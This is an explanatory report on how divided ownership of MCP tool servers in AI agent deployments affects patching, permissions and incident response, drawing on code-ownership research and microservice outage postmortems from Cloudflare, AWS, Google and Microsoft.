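# Divided ownership of tool servers in AI agent deployments: effects on patching, permissions and incident response

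## What is a tool server, and who owns the parts of an agent deployment?

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by repeatedly choosing an action and reading the result. A language model by itself only produces text, so it needs other software to look up an order or refund a customer. A tool server is a program that provides such actions, called tools, to an agent. Agents usually connect to tool servers through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that the AI company Anthropic introduced in November 2024. Any application that follows MCP can use any server that follows it, so a single agent can depend on a dozen servers from unrelated developers.

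Who owns which parts of such a deployment affects the everyday work of patching known flaws, keeping each program's permissions as approved, and responding to incidents.

### One tool call, from request to result

A fictional retailer uses an agent to answer customer complaints. A customer writes that a kettle arrived broken and asks for a refund. The application that receives the message and runs the agent is called the host. Real hosts include Claude Desktop and the code editors Cursor and Visual Studio Code. At runtime, the host reads a configuration file that lists the servers to use (Tounoussi, Sayagh and colleagues, 2026, *MCP-Eco*). For each server on the list, the host creates a client, a component that communicates only with that server (Model Context Protocol, *Architecture overview*).

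Each client then sends its server a `tools/list` request. The server returns an entry for every tool it offers, with a name, a plain-language description and a schema of the expected inputs. An entry from the retailer's refund server might be named `issue_refund`, with the description "Refund all or part of an order" and two inputs, an order number and an amount. The host merges the lists from all its servers and gives the result to the model, which uses the descriptions to select a tool. A badly worded description can therefore change what the agent does.

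The model now outputs a call to `issue_refund` with order 4471 and £38 as inputs. The host may pause here for an employee to confirm. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the specification that governs these messages, recommends that a person always be able to refuse a call, but does not require this. If the call goes ahead, the client sends a `tools/call` request with the tool's name and the two inputs. The refund server checks the inputs, uses its own credential to instruct the payment company's system, and returns a line of text confirming the refund. The host passes that line to the model, which generates a reply to the customer.

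Older descriptions of MCP include an opening handshake between client and server. The revision published on July 28 (Model Context Protocol, 2026) removed the handshake, and every request now carries all the information a server needs to process it.

Nobody in this chain sees all of it. Under Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), the full conversation stays with the host, and a server should not be able to read it or see into other servers. This protects the customer's privacy, but it also means that the refund server's engineers see an order number and an amount, not the sentence that led the model to request the refund. The host's team sees that sentence but can't see inside the refund server. According to the release-candidate post from Model Context Protocol (2026), the July revision standardizes the names of the labels that let a trace follow a call from the host through the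 server to whatever lies behind it. The trace will still be complete only if each owner along the way records and shares its part.

Some problems arise only when a deployment uses more than one server. Tool names need to be unique only within a server, so two servers can both offer a tool named `search` without either owner having made a mistake. The host must then tell the two tools apart.

### Local packages, remote services and registries

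A tool server can run locally or remotely. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) describes a local server as a software package that the host starts on the user's machine, usually after downloading it from a public package registry such as npm. It runs under the user's identity, with access to the user's files, and outsiders cannot reach it over the network. A remote server is a web service that its operator runs on a cloud platform, typically for many clients at once. Padilla reports that by May 2026 the internet-scanning company Censys had found more than 21,000 publicly reachable MCP endpoints.

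Where a tool server runs determines who can change its code. An organisation that runs a local package has its own copy, which it can keep at one version or, if the licence allows, repair without waiting for the author. The operator of a remote server can replace the code for every customer at once, and a customer who dislikes the new version or wants a fix sooner can only ask the operator or disconnect.

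Remote and local servers also differ in how they handle credentials. Under Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), a remote server that restricts access should accept OAuth tokens, which are revocable credentials that let one program act on another service within stated limits called scopes. One organization may issue the tokens while another runs the server. A local server instead gets its credentials from its environment, which in practice often means a key that someone saved on the machine. Authorization is optional in MCP, so a server that requires no credentials still complies.

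Developers find servers through registries, catalogues that map a server's name to its code or network address. According to Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry*, the official registry stores each server's name, a pointer to its package or address, and instructions for starting it, but not its code. It ties each name to a verified GitHub account or internet domain, which establishes who published the entry but not whether the code is safe. The registry leaves security scanning to the package registries and to the marketplaces that copy its entries. It does not accept private servers, so a company that wants its own catalogue has to host one. The announcement from Model Context Protocol (2025) presented the official registry as the upstream source for such company catalogues and described its entries as self-reported by maintainers.

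Almost anyone can maintain a tool server. *From Docs to Descriptions* (2026) notes that any developer, research group or organisation can publish one, and that quality may differ widely between company and personal servers.

### What there is to own

"Who owns this server?" can have several correct answers, because a server in use involves at least seven things that different people may control:

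- the source code, whose owner can accept a repair and publish a release
- the running service, whose owner can update it or switch it off
- the tool descriptions, which steer the model's choice of tool
- the credentials, whose owner can narrow or revoke the server's access
- the upstream system, such as the database or payment service behind the server
- the decision to admit the server into the deployment
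- incident response, meaning the people who act when the server misbehaves

The upstream system is listed separately because most servers are a thin layer over existing software. *A Two-Dimensional Study of the Model Context Protocol* (2026) cites an analysis of 116 official servers in which 89% relied wholly or partly on an existing web interface, and 92% of the tools did little more than pass calls to it. One company may well own both layers of an official server, but when a volunteer writes a server for someone else's product, the layers have different owners from the start.

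One team can also generate the tool description that a model reads while another team is responsible for the service it describes. At Uber, a central gateway uses a language model to turn the interface definitions of more than 10,000 internal services into tool descriptions, according to *How Uber Runs 60,000 AI Agent Tasks Per Week With MCP*, published by AAIF, the Linux Foundation's body for agent standards. The owners of each service choose which tools to expose and can refine the wording.

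A single tool server can need different kinds of credentials for different tasks. *A Gateway Architecture for Enterprise MCP Authentication* (Kumar, Wang and Manoharan, 2026) describes a server for Office 365 mail and calendars. When an employee asks for a summary of unread mail, the request should use a token tied to that employee and reach only that employee's mailbox. A nightly job that compiles the team calendar runs with no person present, so it needs a service account, a credential that belongs to a program.

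*Ownership at Large* (Ahlgren, Berezin and colleagues, 2020), which describes Facebook's system for matching software to owners, gives a definition that fits this situation. An owner is a set of people who take responsibility for an asset. The set may be one person, a team or a whole sub-organisation, and it may vary with the purpose. For example, the people who review changes to a program need not be the people who respond when it breaks. For incidents, the owner is often an on-call rotation, a group whose members take turns to be reachable. If the set is empty, the asset is unowned. The right owner also changes as people move and companies reorganise, so an ownership record that was accurate in January may be wrong by June even if nobody has touched the software.

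That definition separates three conditions that people often confuse. In the first, many people contribute to a single component; thirty engineers may write code for a refund server while one team answers for it. In the second, called ownership fragmentation, each component of a deployment has a good owner but no one answers for the whole. In the third, the deployment contains an unowned server, meaning a component with no owner. Fragmentation and missing owners are the subject here. The first condition is a separate question, though much of the older research on software ownership is about it.

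The usual statistics on public code do not separate these conditions. To study only actively maintained projects, *A Taxonomy of Runtime Faults in Model Context Protocol Servers* (2026) excluded repositories that were archived or disabled, or that had fewer than five contributors, no open issues, fewer than 100 commits or little sign of outside interest. That removed 1,301 repositories and left 473. The removed repositories cannot all be counted as ownerless. Some archived projects may have no owner, even with forty past contributors, but the filter also excluded any project run by a lone author who answers every bug report the same day and is therefore an owner in Facebook's sense. The figure does suggest that small or quiet projects make up much of the public supply.

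### A retailer with six servers

The fictional retailer's support agent uses six tool servers. The agent team runs the host. The ticketing and mail servers each belong to an outside vendor, and the agent reaches the mail server with an OAuth token. An internal data team runs a server that reports warehouse stock and shipments. The document converter, which turns customers' attachments into plain text, is an open-source package with a single maintainer. The database server, which looks up past orders, is an internal fork of an open-source project that is now archived. The engineer who copied and adapted the project has since left the retailer. Finance engineers built and run the refund server.

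| Server | Code and tool descriptions | Running service | Credential | Upstream system | Admitted by | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ticketing (remote) | Ticketing vendor | Ticketing vendor | Support department | Ticketing vendor | Support department | Ticketing vendor's help desk |
| Warehouse data (internal) | Data team | Data team | Data team | Logistics department | Agent team | Data team's on-call rotation |
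| Document converter (local package) | One volunteer | Agent team | None of its own; runs with the host's permissions | None; reads local files | One developer on the agent team | Nobody has agreed to it |
| Database (internal fork) | Nobody | Nobody; the platform team owns only the machine | Nobody; the departed engineer's password still works | Database team | The departed engineer | Nobody |
| Mail (remote, OAuth) | Mail vendor | Mail vendor | IT department | Mail vendor | IT department | Mail vendor and IT department |
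| Refunds (internal) | Finance engineers | Finance engineers | Finance engineers | Payment company | Finance and support departments | Finance engineers' on-call rotation |

Only the database server has no owner, and this would be easy to miss because the server still works and both the machine it runs on and the database it connects to have attentive owners. Ownership of the converter is less clear. Its maintainer may be conscientious but is a volunteer with no obligation to the retailer, and the agent team runs the program but has not agreed to maintain it. The agent team can disconnect any of the six servers by editing one configuration file, but it cannot publish a fix for any of them. The most it could do alone is patch its own copy of the converter.

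### How firms came to have dozens of servers

Public servers are easier to count than private ones, but still hard to count accurately. *TheMCPCompany* (Esfandiarpoor, Bach and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey that found 17,845 server projects on GitHub in June 2025. A year later, Tounoussi and colleagues listed 78,302 candidate servers. The two counts can't be used to calculate a growth rate, because the later one also drew on server directories and package registries and, its compilers warn, includes false positives.

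Neither count covers the servers that companies build for themselves. The evidence on those comes mostly from engineers' accounts of their own workplaces. Kumar and colleagues describe large organisations going from no internally built servers to dozens within a year. A team that wanted the company's AI assistant to be able to use its service could build a server in an afternoon, and teams did so without coordinating. These servers covered data warehouses, monitoring platforms, ticketing systems and more. Kumar and colleagues name no firm and give no exact count, and they have some reason to make the earlier situation look bad, because they are arguing for a central gateway that they built to fix it.

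Other accounts also suggest that use is growing. Tan Wang, an engineer at Pinterest, wrote in March 2026 that in about a year the company had gone from mild interest in MCP to a growing set of servers with a central registry. A conference talk written up by AAIF describes teams behind company firewalls connecting agents to sales records, internal wikis and data stores every day. These accounts don't show how common it is for a firm to run dozens of servers, and companies that publish engineering posts are probably ahead of the rest.

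At the firm Kumar and colleagues describe, nearly every server belonged to the team that built it. Each team also decided who could call its server. Some required no credential, reasoning that the server was internal. Others gave every caller the same key, and a few set up OAuth properly. Where logs existed, they were incompatible, so finding out which user had called which tool on a given day meant piecing together records from a dozen systems. When an employee left, someone had to contact each server team separately to cancel that person's access.

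## Does weak or divided ownership make software fail more often?

Software components that many people edit and nobody leads tend to have more bugs. The evidence is strongest at Microsoft and less consistent elsewhere. Nearly all of it concerns many people working on a single component rather than many components with separate owners.

### Windows Vista and Windows 7

*Don't Touch My Code!*, a 2011 paper by Bird, Nagappan and colleagues, compared ownership with failures in two versions of Windows. They studied binaries, which are compiled files such as .dll or .exe files and can each combine hundreds of source files. For each binary, they counted the commits, or recorded code changes, that each engineer had made since the previous release. Engineers with less than 5% of the commits were minor contributors, and the rest were major contributors. Top ownership was the most active engineer's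 share of the commits. If five engineers made 60, 30, 4, 3 and 3 of a binary's 100 commits, the binary had two major contributors, three minor contributors and a top ownership of 60%.

The 5% cutoff was arbitrary, but Foucault, Falleri and Blanc, who later repeated the study on other projects, note in *Code ownership in open-source software* (2014) that cutoffs between 2% and 10% had given similar results.

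In *Don't Touch My Code!*, a review with the same title as the study, Wilson (2011) reproduces the correlations below. They are rank correlations, so 1 means binaries that score higher on a measure always have more failures, −1 means they always have fewer, and 0 means no relation.

| Measure | Vista, before release | Vista, after release | Windows 7, before release | Windows 7, after release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
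| Minor contributors | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.93 | 0.25 |
| All contributors | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.92 | 0.24 |
| Major contributors | 0.26 | 0.29 | −0.40 | −0.14 |
| Top ownership | −0.49 | −0.49 | −0.29 | −0.02 |
| Complexity | 0.70 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.37 |
| Churn (amount of code changed) | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.26 |
| Size | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.26 |

The number of minor contributors correlated more strongly with failures before release than size, churn or complexity did. For Windows 7, the correlations with failures after release are all low because many binaries had no reported failures yet when the researchers did the analysis.

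More engineers work on large binaries, which also contain more bugs, so a raw correlation between the number of contributors and failures is weak evidence that divided ownership causes failures. Bird and colleagues used multiple regression to control for size, churn and complexity. Binaries with more minor contributors still had more failures, before and after release, in both versions of Windows.

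The rows for minor contributors and all contributors are almost identical, so the correlations can't show whether failures come from small contributions or from the number of people contributing. Dependencies may also explain both the minor contributions and the failures. *A Mosaic of Perspectives* (Suomi, Ihantola and colleagues, 2025) recounts that a minor contributor to one binary was often a major contributor to another that was linked to it by a dependency. A binary that many other components depend on would draw edits from outsiders and also have more ways to fail, even if every outsider's edit were flawless.

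### The organisation chart as a predictor

Three years earlier, in *The Influence of Organizational Structure on Software Quality*, Nagappan, Murphy and Basili asked whether they could use Microsoft's organisation chart to identify the Vista binaries most likely to fail. They studied 3,404 binaries, totalling more than 50 million lines of code, and counted failures in the first six months after release.

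The researchers described each binary with eight measures. Some counted the engineers who had edited it, the past editors who had left the company, and the edits themselves. Others measured how the work was distributed across the organisation chart. One was the level of the manager whose staff had made more than 75% of the edits. The more senior that manager was, the more widely the work was spread. Another counted the organisations that had each made more than 10% of the edits.

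The researchers used all eight measures in a logistic regression to estimate the probability that a binary is failure-prone. They fitted it on two thirds of the binaries, tested it on the rest, and repeated this with 50 random splits. In their overall comparison, the organisational model had a precision of 86.2% (the share of flagged binaries that were failure-prone) and a recall of 84.0% (the share of failure-prone binaries that were flagged). A model based on churn had 78.6% precision and 79.9% recall, and one based on bugs found before release had 73.8% and 62.9%.

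This is impressive prediction, but it gives little evidence about which feature of the organisation matters. The number of edits is close to churn, and the number of engineers would matter even if they were all in one team. Engineers' familiarity with the code may matter too. A binary carried over from an earlier Windows had 31 engineers on average, only two of whom had worked on it for Windows Server 2003.

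Physical distance between developers seems to have mattered little. In *Does Distributed Development Affect Software Quality?*, Bird, Nagappan and colleagues found a negligible difference in failures between Vista components from distributed teams and those from teams in one place. The difference shrank further when they controlled for the number of developers.

### Replications

*Code Ownership and Software Quality*, a 2015 replication by Greiler, Herzig and Czerwonka, extended the work to four Microsoft products: Office, Office 365, Exchange and Windows. The researchers studied source files and their directories because a product team can't easily split a binary to give it a clearer owner. Most files had only one or two contributors in a release, which made a 5% ownership threshold useless, so they raised it to 50%.

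Their classifier used ownership measures to separate code with at least one bug fix from code with none. For directories, its median precision was 0.76 and its median recall 0.60. For single files, precision was similar, at 0.74, but recall fell to 0.38, so the classifier missed most buggy files. A comparison model that used only the number of edits had a precision of 0.19.

Causation could also run the other way, since buggy files attract people who come to fix them. Greiler and colleagues left bug-fixing commits out of their ownership measures, then repeated the analysis with those commits included and got very similar results. They also found that files without a majority contributor had, on average, about six times as many bugs as files with one. This comparison doesn't adjust for file size or activity, which may explain some of the gap. Measures based on the organisation chart correlated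 only weakly with bugs, though they had done better in the Vista study.

Interviews with six Office engineers suggest that "weak" ownership covers two different arrangements, which can produce the same commit counts. Office discourages strong individual ownership and encourages people to move around, but an expert in the area approves each change. The engineers worried about files that, to their surprise, several people had been changing at once, but not about files they knew a group maintained together. Greiler and colleagues call the group arrangement collective ownership and suspect that the other is non-ownership, in which nobody is accountable.

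Open-source projects gave weaker results. Foucault and colleagues studied seven Java projects, including Apache Ant, Lucene and Log4J. At the level of packages, which are groups of related files, 17 of 56 correlations between ownership and bugs were stronger than 0.50, but only one was after they controlled for size. At the level of single files, none had reached 0.50 even before that control. In Equinox, an Eclipse project, packages with higher top ownership in the latest release even had more bugs.

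Foucault and colleagues attribute this to "heroes", the few developers who do most of the work in many open-source projects, but their data give this explanation limited support because the correlations were no weaker in hero-led projects than in the others. The 5% threshold for minor contributors may be a simpler explanation. Someone with one commit to a file counts as a minor contributor only if the file has more than 20 commits, and two of the seven projects had no minor contributors in the latest release. Still, Foucault's result is consistent with an earlier comparison. *An Analysis of the Effect of Code Ownership on Software Quality* (Gall, Devanbu and colleagues, 2010) found the strongest relationship in Vista, a weaker one in the Eclipse programming environment and the weakest in the Firefox browser.

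*Examining Ownership Models in Software Teams* (Koana, Le and colleagues, 2024), the broadest survey, reviewed 79 papers and found 28 definitions of ownership. It then repeated three of the studies on nine projects at Brightsquid, a Canadian company that makes secure messaging software for healthcare. The average correlation between minor contributors and bugs was only 0.17. This is a partial failure to replicate the Windows study, though readers sometimes take it as a complete one. Top ownership had an average correlation of −0.63 with bugs, stronger than in Windows, and the total number of contributors had an average correlation of 0.69. The abstract reports no strong link between bugs and the number of developers who modify a file, but the weak correlation behind that statement, 0.28, is for the number of modifications.

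Having more major contributors was associated with more bugs at Brightsquid (0.68), unlike in Windows 7. Koana and colleagues attribute both differences to how the company works. Brightsquid assigns a customer's request to a developer who knows the customer, so many people make small changes to the same file. Its major contributors mostly work on core features, which get more use and testing, and therefore more bug reports. These explanations are plausible, but the study did not test them.

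Who owns a file can depend on how ownership is measured. In *Code Ownership*, Thongtanunam and Tantithamthavorn (2024) compared two methods on 25 releases of seven open-source systems. One method credits people for commits during the current development cycle, and the other for lines that survive in the released file. For the typical file, the two methods had at most 40% of their developers in common, and in five of the seven systems the typical file had none in common. Commit counts were the better guide to bugs, but they give no owner for files that went unchanged during the cycle, which made up 19% of files in one system and 67% in another.

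Across these studies, the number of people who edit a component is more consistently associated with bugs than the number of minor contributors is. It correlated with bugs in Windows and at Brightsquid, and it was the best single predictor of buggy files in most of the products that Greiler and colleagues examined. But Suomi and colleagues cite one study that found no strong correlation between the number of developers and defects, and another in which buggy code was more likely to have a single author.

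### How Facebook keeps track of owners

Commits are only one sign of who should be responsible for a piece of software. Facebook's Ownesty system, which Ahlgren and colleagues describe, uses many others. It covers a few hundred types of asset, including source files, database tables and configurations.

Ownesty starts from Facebook's existing record of who owns each asset. It searches logs for interactions between people and assets, such as an engineer running an administrative command on a database. It also reads the assets themselves, since a build file may name an on-call rotation. Simple rules can often narrow thousands of employees to between 3 and 100 plausible owners. A machine-learning model then ranks them, trained on earlier cases in which people accepted or rejected a suggested owner. The developers favour decision trees because an employee who receives a recommendation needs to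 see the reason for it. If someone accepts, the record changes and the decision becomes training data.

Ahlgren and colleagues counted about 10,000 owner changes in four months among about 100,000 scheduled data pipelines, an important type of asset at Facebook. That averages roughly 80 a day, but on several days hundreds of pipelines changed owner because Facebook was prioritizing ownership work. Some of the changes were therefore deliberate clean-up, and a pipeline that changed owner twice would count twice. The figure shows how much upkeep ownership records need, but not how quickly they would naturally go out of date.

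Ahlgren and colleagues report no accuracy figures and don't say whether better records led to fewer failures. They acknowledge that some cases have no good answer, such as when the best candidate has just left the company. The retailer's database server is one such case. A similar system could suggest the platform team or the database team from their logs, but one of them would still have to agree. It would be little help with the ticketing and mail servers, because the retailer has no logs of what the vendors' engineers do.

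### From one component to six servers

The measure from the Windows study gives odd results when applied to the retailer's deployment. The document converter gets the best possible score, with 100% top ownership and no minor contributors, because it has only one maintainer, but that maintainer has no obligation to the retailer. The database server has had no commits since its author left, so counting commits identifies no owner. Counting surviving lines would probably identify the people who wrote the original project and the engineer who left, so neither method identifies anyone who would answer a call at night.

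Public tool servers also tend to have fewer contributors than Vista binaries did. *A Two-Dimensional Study of the Model Context Protocol* cites research that found a median of four active contributors per MCP repository, whereas an average of 31 engineers worked on each older binary in Vista. Having many occasional contributors is therefore unlikely to be the main problem for most of these servers.

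Dividing a system among owners is sometimes recommended. Li, Ahmad and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Organizational Decoupling in Microservices Through Key Developer Allocation*, describe "one microservice per team" as widely advocated but not commonly adopted. (Microservices are small, separately running programs that together make up an application.) They say problems start when developers contribute heavily to several services at once, which ties the teams together. By that standard, the refund server is well arranged because it has its own finance engineers. Taken alone, the code-ownership studies would favour six servers with six dedicated teams over six servers that everyone edits.

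Some inferences carry over, mostly about what happens inside one server. An internal server that many teams occasionally edit deserves closer review, particularly if no one approves the changes. Having many editors may matter for security as well as ordinary bugs. Greiler and colleagues cite a study of Linux in which files changed by more than nine developers were 16 times as likely to contain a security flaw.

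Servers whose owners have left or exist only on paper are also a concern. Suomi and colleagues cite research in which test suites belonging to departed engineers were less effective, and a study in which shortcuts and postponed repairs built up faster when the team that owned a component was not its main contributor. Neither study involved tool servers, but the retailer's database server closely fits the first case, in which the owner had left.

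Naming a team may not be enough, either. At Meta, engineers could ask a whole group to review a code change, and each member could assume that someone else would do it. *Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation* (2023) reports that the company reduced this problem by randomly picking one of the three most suitable reviewers. The retailer lists both the mail vendor and its own IT department as responsible for incidents on the mail server, so each could assume that the other will respond. It is unclear whether they would do so during an outage, when the pressure to act is much greater.

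None of these studies compares a deployment with many owners to a similar one with a single owner, so they can't show that divided ownership makes an agent fail more often. They count bugs inside components, but a fault may lie in what one server's team assumes about another. The evidence on such faults comes from postmortems of microservice failures.

The studies also provide little evidence about patching or permissions. They record how many bugs a component had, not how long a known flaw stayed open or whether a credential kept more access than it needed. Several count a bug only once someone has fixed it, so an abandoned server would appear to have no bugs. Research on patching therefore has to start from the date a flaw became public and include flaws that nobody has fixed.

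## What do microservice postmortems show about failures between owners?

Microservices call one another over a network, and each usually belongs to a different team. For example, an online shop's checkout page may call one team's price service and another team's payment service before it can display a total. Microservices are the closest well-documented precedent for an agent's tool servers, because in both cases the team that owns the calling program usually can't repair the program it calls. Large cloud companies publish postmortems, written accounts of an incident's causes and handling, so outsiders can sometimes follow a failure from one service to the next.

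### Failures in which every part works as designed

NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter because its own software used metric units while software from the contractor, Lockheed Martin, used US customary units. Tang, Bhandari and colleagues (2023), in *Fail through the Cracks*, call this a classic cross-system interaction failure. In such a failure, two independently maintained systems each behave correctly by their own specification, but something goes wrong when one calls the other. The term excludes dependency failures, in which the called system is down.

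The researchers read 55 public incident reports: 20 each from Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure, and all 15 that Amazon Web Services (AWS) had published. Eleven of the incidents (20%) were interaction failures. They lasted between 10 minutes and 19 hours, with a median of 106 minutes, and eight disrupted other companies' or teams' services. In one, a monitor that Google had deregistered reported zero usage for the company's User-ID system. A quota system treated the zero as the expected load and cut User-ID's resources, which disrupted YouTube and Gmail.

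The public reports rarely had enough detail to explain a failure at the level of code, so Tang and colleagues turned to seven open-source data systems that companies often run together, including Spark, Hive and Kafka. They found 1,428 serious, resolved issues that mentioned at least two of the seven. In a sample of 360, they identified 120 interaction failures, most of which had mundane causes.

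| What the two systems disagreed about | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Data, including names, formats and meanings | 61 | Spark rejected negative file sizes, but the storage system HDFS used −1 as the size of a compressed file |
| Configuration and monitoring | 39 | Spark's component for talking to Hive ignored the user's login settings |
| Control, such as scheduling and allocating resources | 20 | Flink repeated a request every half second, but YARN needed longer to answer and ended up with thousands of requests |

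In 89 of the 120 cases, a program or job crashed. Tang and colleagues caution that people are more likely to notice and report crashes than silent errors, so silent errors are probably more common in practice than in this sample.

Developers merged fixes for 115 of the failures, and the calling system's developers wrote all but one of them. They had more to gain, and a change to the called system could have broken its other callers. In 46 cases, the fix only added a check or handled the error. After the file-size failure, for example, Spark's developers made Spark accept a file size of −1, but other programs that read HDFS files could still fail the same way.

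More than half of these fixes were in connectors, the modules that a project maintains to communicate with a particular outside system, although connectors made up less than 5% of the code. A tool server does much the same job, since it translates between an agent and existing software. But Spark's developers own Spark's connectors, whereas the fictional retailer's agent team can edit only its own copy of one of its six servers. If similar mismatches occur with tool servers, the team with the best reason to fix them will often have no access to the code. This is an inference, since the study predates MCP.

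Ordinary testing would miss many of these mismatches. Only 6% of Spark's integration tests involved another system that Spark depends on. When the researchers wrote data through Spark or Hive and read it back through various Spark and Hive interfaces, they found 15 discrepancies, even though developers had already fixed many earlier ones.

### A permission change at Cloudflare

Cloudflare runs a network that speeds up and filters traffic between websites and their visitors. On November 18, 2025, much of that traffic failed for about three hours. In a postmortem published the same day, Cloudflare (2025) traced the problem to a database.

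At 11:05 UTC, engineers changed the database's permissions so that users could see descriptions of some underlying tables they could already access. The change worked as intended. But another program queried the same database every five minutes to build a "feature file", a list of the traits a machine-learning model uses to recognise bots. The query asked for a table's columns without specifying a database, because until then it had only returned columns from one. After the change, it also returned duplicates from a second.

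The feature file normally listed about 60 traits, and the software that routes Cloudflare's traffic reserved memory for at most 200. The new file exceeded that limit, and Cloudflare's systems sent it to every machine on the network. The newer version of the routing software crashed and returned error pages. The older version kept running but gave all traffic a bot score of zero, so customers who blocked suspected bots also blocked real visitors.

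Two unstated assumptions had failed. One was that the query would return only one database's columns, and the other was that a file made inside the company would always fit. Cloudflare now plans to check its own configuration files as strictly as it checks user input.

Engineers were updating the database in stages as a precaution, which made the diagnosis harder because the query returned bad results only when it ran on a part they had already updated. The network failed, recovered and failed again as good and bad files alternated, which led the responders to suspect an attack. They stopped the bad files at 14:24, almost three hours after the first errors.

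Cloudflare's postmortem doesn't name the teams that owned the database, the query or the routing software. We can reasonably infer that they were different teams, because the three do such different jobs. But Cloudflare doesn't confirm this, and a single team can also forget its own assumptions.

### Google's blank fields and Cloudflare's logins

An outage on June 12, 2025 crossed a boundary between companies, so there is less doubt about ownership. Many Cloudflare products use the company's storage service, Workers KV, for settings and login data. Part of that service's central data store ran on an outside cloud provider. *Cloudflare service outage June 12, 2025* (Hartman and Desai, 2025) doesn't name the provider, but the network-monitoring company ThousandEyes attributes the outage to Google Cloud.

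The software developer Simon Willison (2025) quotes Google's explanation of the crashes. Google had added code to Service Control, which checks customers' quotas, and released it region by region. The faulty part ran only after a particular kind of policy change, so it never ran during the staged release. On June 12, someone added a policy with fields accidentally left blank, and Google's database copied it around the world within seconds. The code couldn't handle the blanks and crashed repeatedly in every region.

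At Cloudflare, about 90% of requests to Workers KV failed. Cloudflare Access, which companies use to control who can log in to their internal applications, refused every login that relied on a user's identity. Its designers had chosen to refuse logins when Access can't check a policy, because letting everyone in would be worse. Cloudflare had built Workers KV to have no single point of failure, but that assumption was weak because the service still relied on a central store, and engineers had removed one storage provider during a redesign.

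This was a dependency failure for Cloudflare by Tang's definition, because the outside storage was unavailable. A customer may be able to do little about such a failure. Cloudflare's teams began building ways around Workers KV, but their services recovered only when the provider's storage did. The outage lasted 2 hours and 28 minutes.

Hartman and Desai are unusually direct about ownership. They call the outage a failure on Cloudflare's part and write that "we are ultimately responsible for our chosen dependencies". Cloudflare couldn't repair the provider's software, but it accepted responsibility for choosing the provider and for designing around a possible failure. At the retailer, the IT department would have the equivalent responsibility for the mail server because it allowed the server into the deployment, even though only the vendor can fix it.

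In both outages, engineers released a change in stages, but the data that caused the damage reached machines everywhere almost at once. Tool descriptions are also data, and the operator of a remote server can change them for every customer just as quickly.

### An invalid answer at AWS

AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* covers a longer outage, on October 19 and 20, 2025. The outage began with a race condition, a fault that appears only when events happen in an unlucky order. AWS runs several copies of a program that updates the network addresses of DynamoDB, its database service. One copy, running late, applied an old set of addresses. Another copy then deleted that set because it was out of date, which left DynamoDB's main address in northern Virginia empty.

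This first fault was inside one service's automation, so it is poor evidence about failures between owners. How the outage spread is more relevant. Customers could reach DynamoDB again by 2:40 a.m. Pacific time, but launches of new virtual servers didn't return to normal until 1:50 p.m. The system that manages the physical machines had lost track of which ones it could use, and then became overloaded while trying to reconnect to all of them. AWS had no established procedure for recovering from this. Later, the load balancers, which distribute traffic, began checking new servers before their network connections were ready. The checks failed, so automation took healthy capacity out of service.

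AWS's support site switched to another region, as its designers had intended, but customers still couldn't open or view support cases for almost three hours. The site relied on another system for account information and was designed to bypass that system if requests to it failed. Instead, the system returned invalid answers, and the site acted on them and blocked legitimate customers.

AWS doesn't identify the owners of the support site or the account system. As with Cloudflare's November outage, separate ownership is an inference.

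### Autonomy and containment

Dividing an application among teams also has advantages. Xu and Sun (2024) observe in *Cross-System Interaction Failures* that microservices make each part smaller and simpler, but the interactions between parts more complex. A team with its own service can also release a repair without waiting for other teams. During Cloudflare's November outage, engineers patched Workers KV to bypass the failing routing software at about 13:05, more than an hour before anyone stopped the bad file, and errors in the services that relied on Workers KV then declined. The refund server's engineers could likewise fix a bug in an afternoon without consulting the owners of the other five servers.

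Separate services can also keep a fault from spreading. Cloudflare's June outage did not directly affect its DNS, cache and firewall services. During the AWS outage, virtual servers that were already running stayed healthy. This protection probably came from how the systems depended on one another and had little to do with who managed them. Services run by two teams with separate budgets and managers can still fail together if they rely on the same gateway.

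Microsoft had such a failure on November 12, 2026. According to its final report (Microsoft, 2026), a Windows defect affected a configuration used on the network gateways of Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service. The defect stayed hidden until North American use peaked while maintenance had reduced capacity and traffic from the messaging service Teams had shifted to the Exchange gateways. Microsoft considers that combination normal, and it would have caused no disruption without the defect.

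During the Microsoft 365 outage, each time a server stopped responding, its traffic moved to a healthy one, which then failed too. Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug*, reports that more than 80% of the servers were unresponsive within two hours. Email users lost service partly because of where Teams traffic went. The defect dated from a July update, so engineers couldn't remove it quickly with the usual methods of undoing a recent change and had to write a new update. Windows, Teams and Exchange are separate products and almost certainly have separate owners, but Microsoft doesn't discuss in its summary whether that contributed to the outage.

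Teams can release changes often and still limit the damage from a bad one. After the November outage and a smaller one in December 2025, Cloudflare began its "Code Orange: Fail Small" programme to stop individual mistakes from becoming major outages. Cloudflare later reported that one system had started more than 50 deployments in a week, each spreading across the network in waves. This suggests that independent releases by many tool server owners are less worrying if each change reaches a few agents first.

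### Which failures reach the public

Published postmortems are a selected sample. AWS commits to a public summary only when an incident has broad and significant customer impact, for example by affecting a significant percentage of a service's infrastructure, so a misunderstanding between two teams that causes errors in a few hundred orders would not qualify.

Even large outages often have no full public explanation. In *Incidents in the news*, Hochstein (2026) lists nine that made headlines in less than a week in November 2026. He found no details of how systems failed at Anthropic, United Airlines or Marriott. He also found no public report from the software company Workday, only other organisations' accounts of what it had told them. Microsoft initially gave its full report only to customers, although someone appeared to have posted it on Reddit.

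Explanations of a failure can also change. According to Constantin, Microsoft said in its preliminary account that an unrelated issue had removed nearly 14% of the gateways' capacity. In the final report, Microsoft attributed the reduced capacity to planned maintenance.

Postmortems rarely discuss the organisational causes of a failure. Cloudflare and AWS explain queries, memory limits and timing in detail, but not whether one team knew what another had assumed. Only 4 of the 11 reports on interaction failures that Tang and colleagues studied mentioned a code fix for the interaction. Companies may prefer giving a technical explanation to saying publicly which team was at fault.

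The postmortems are better evidence of how failures cross boundaries than of how often divided ownership causes them. Interaction failures made up 20% of the incidents, but without a comparison group, the postmortems can't show whether a single owner would have avoided them. More candid postmortems would have the same limitation.

### When the caller is a model

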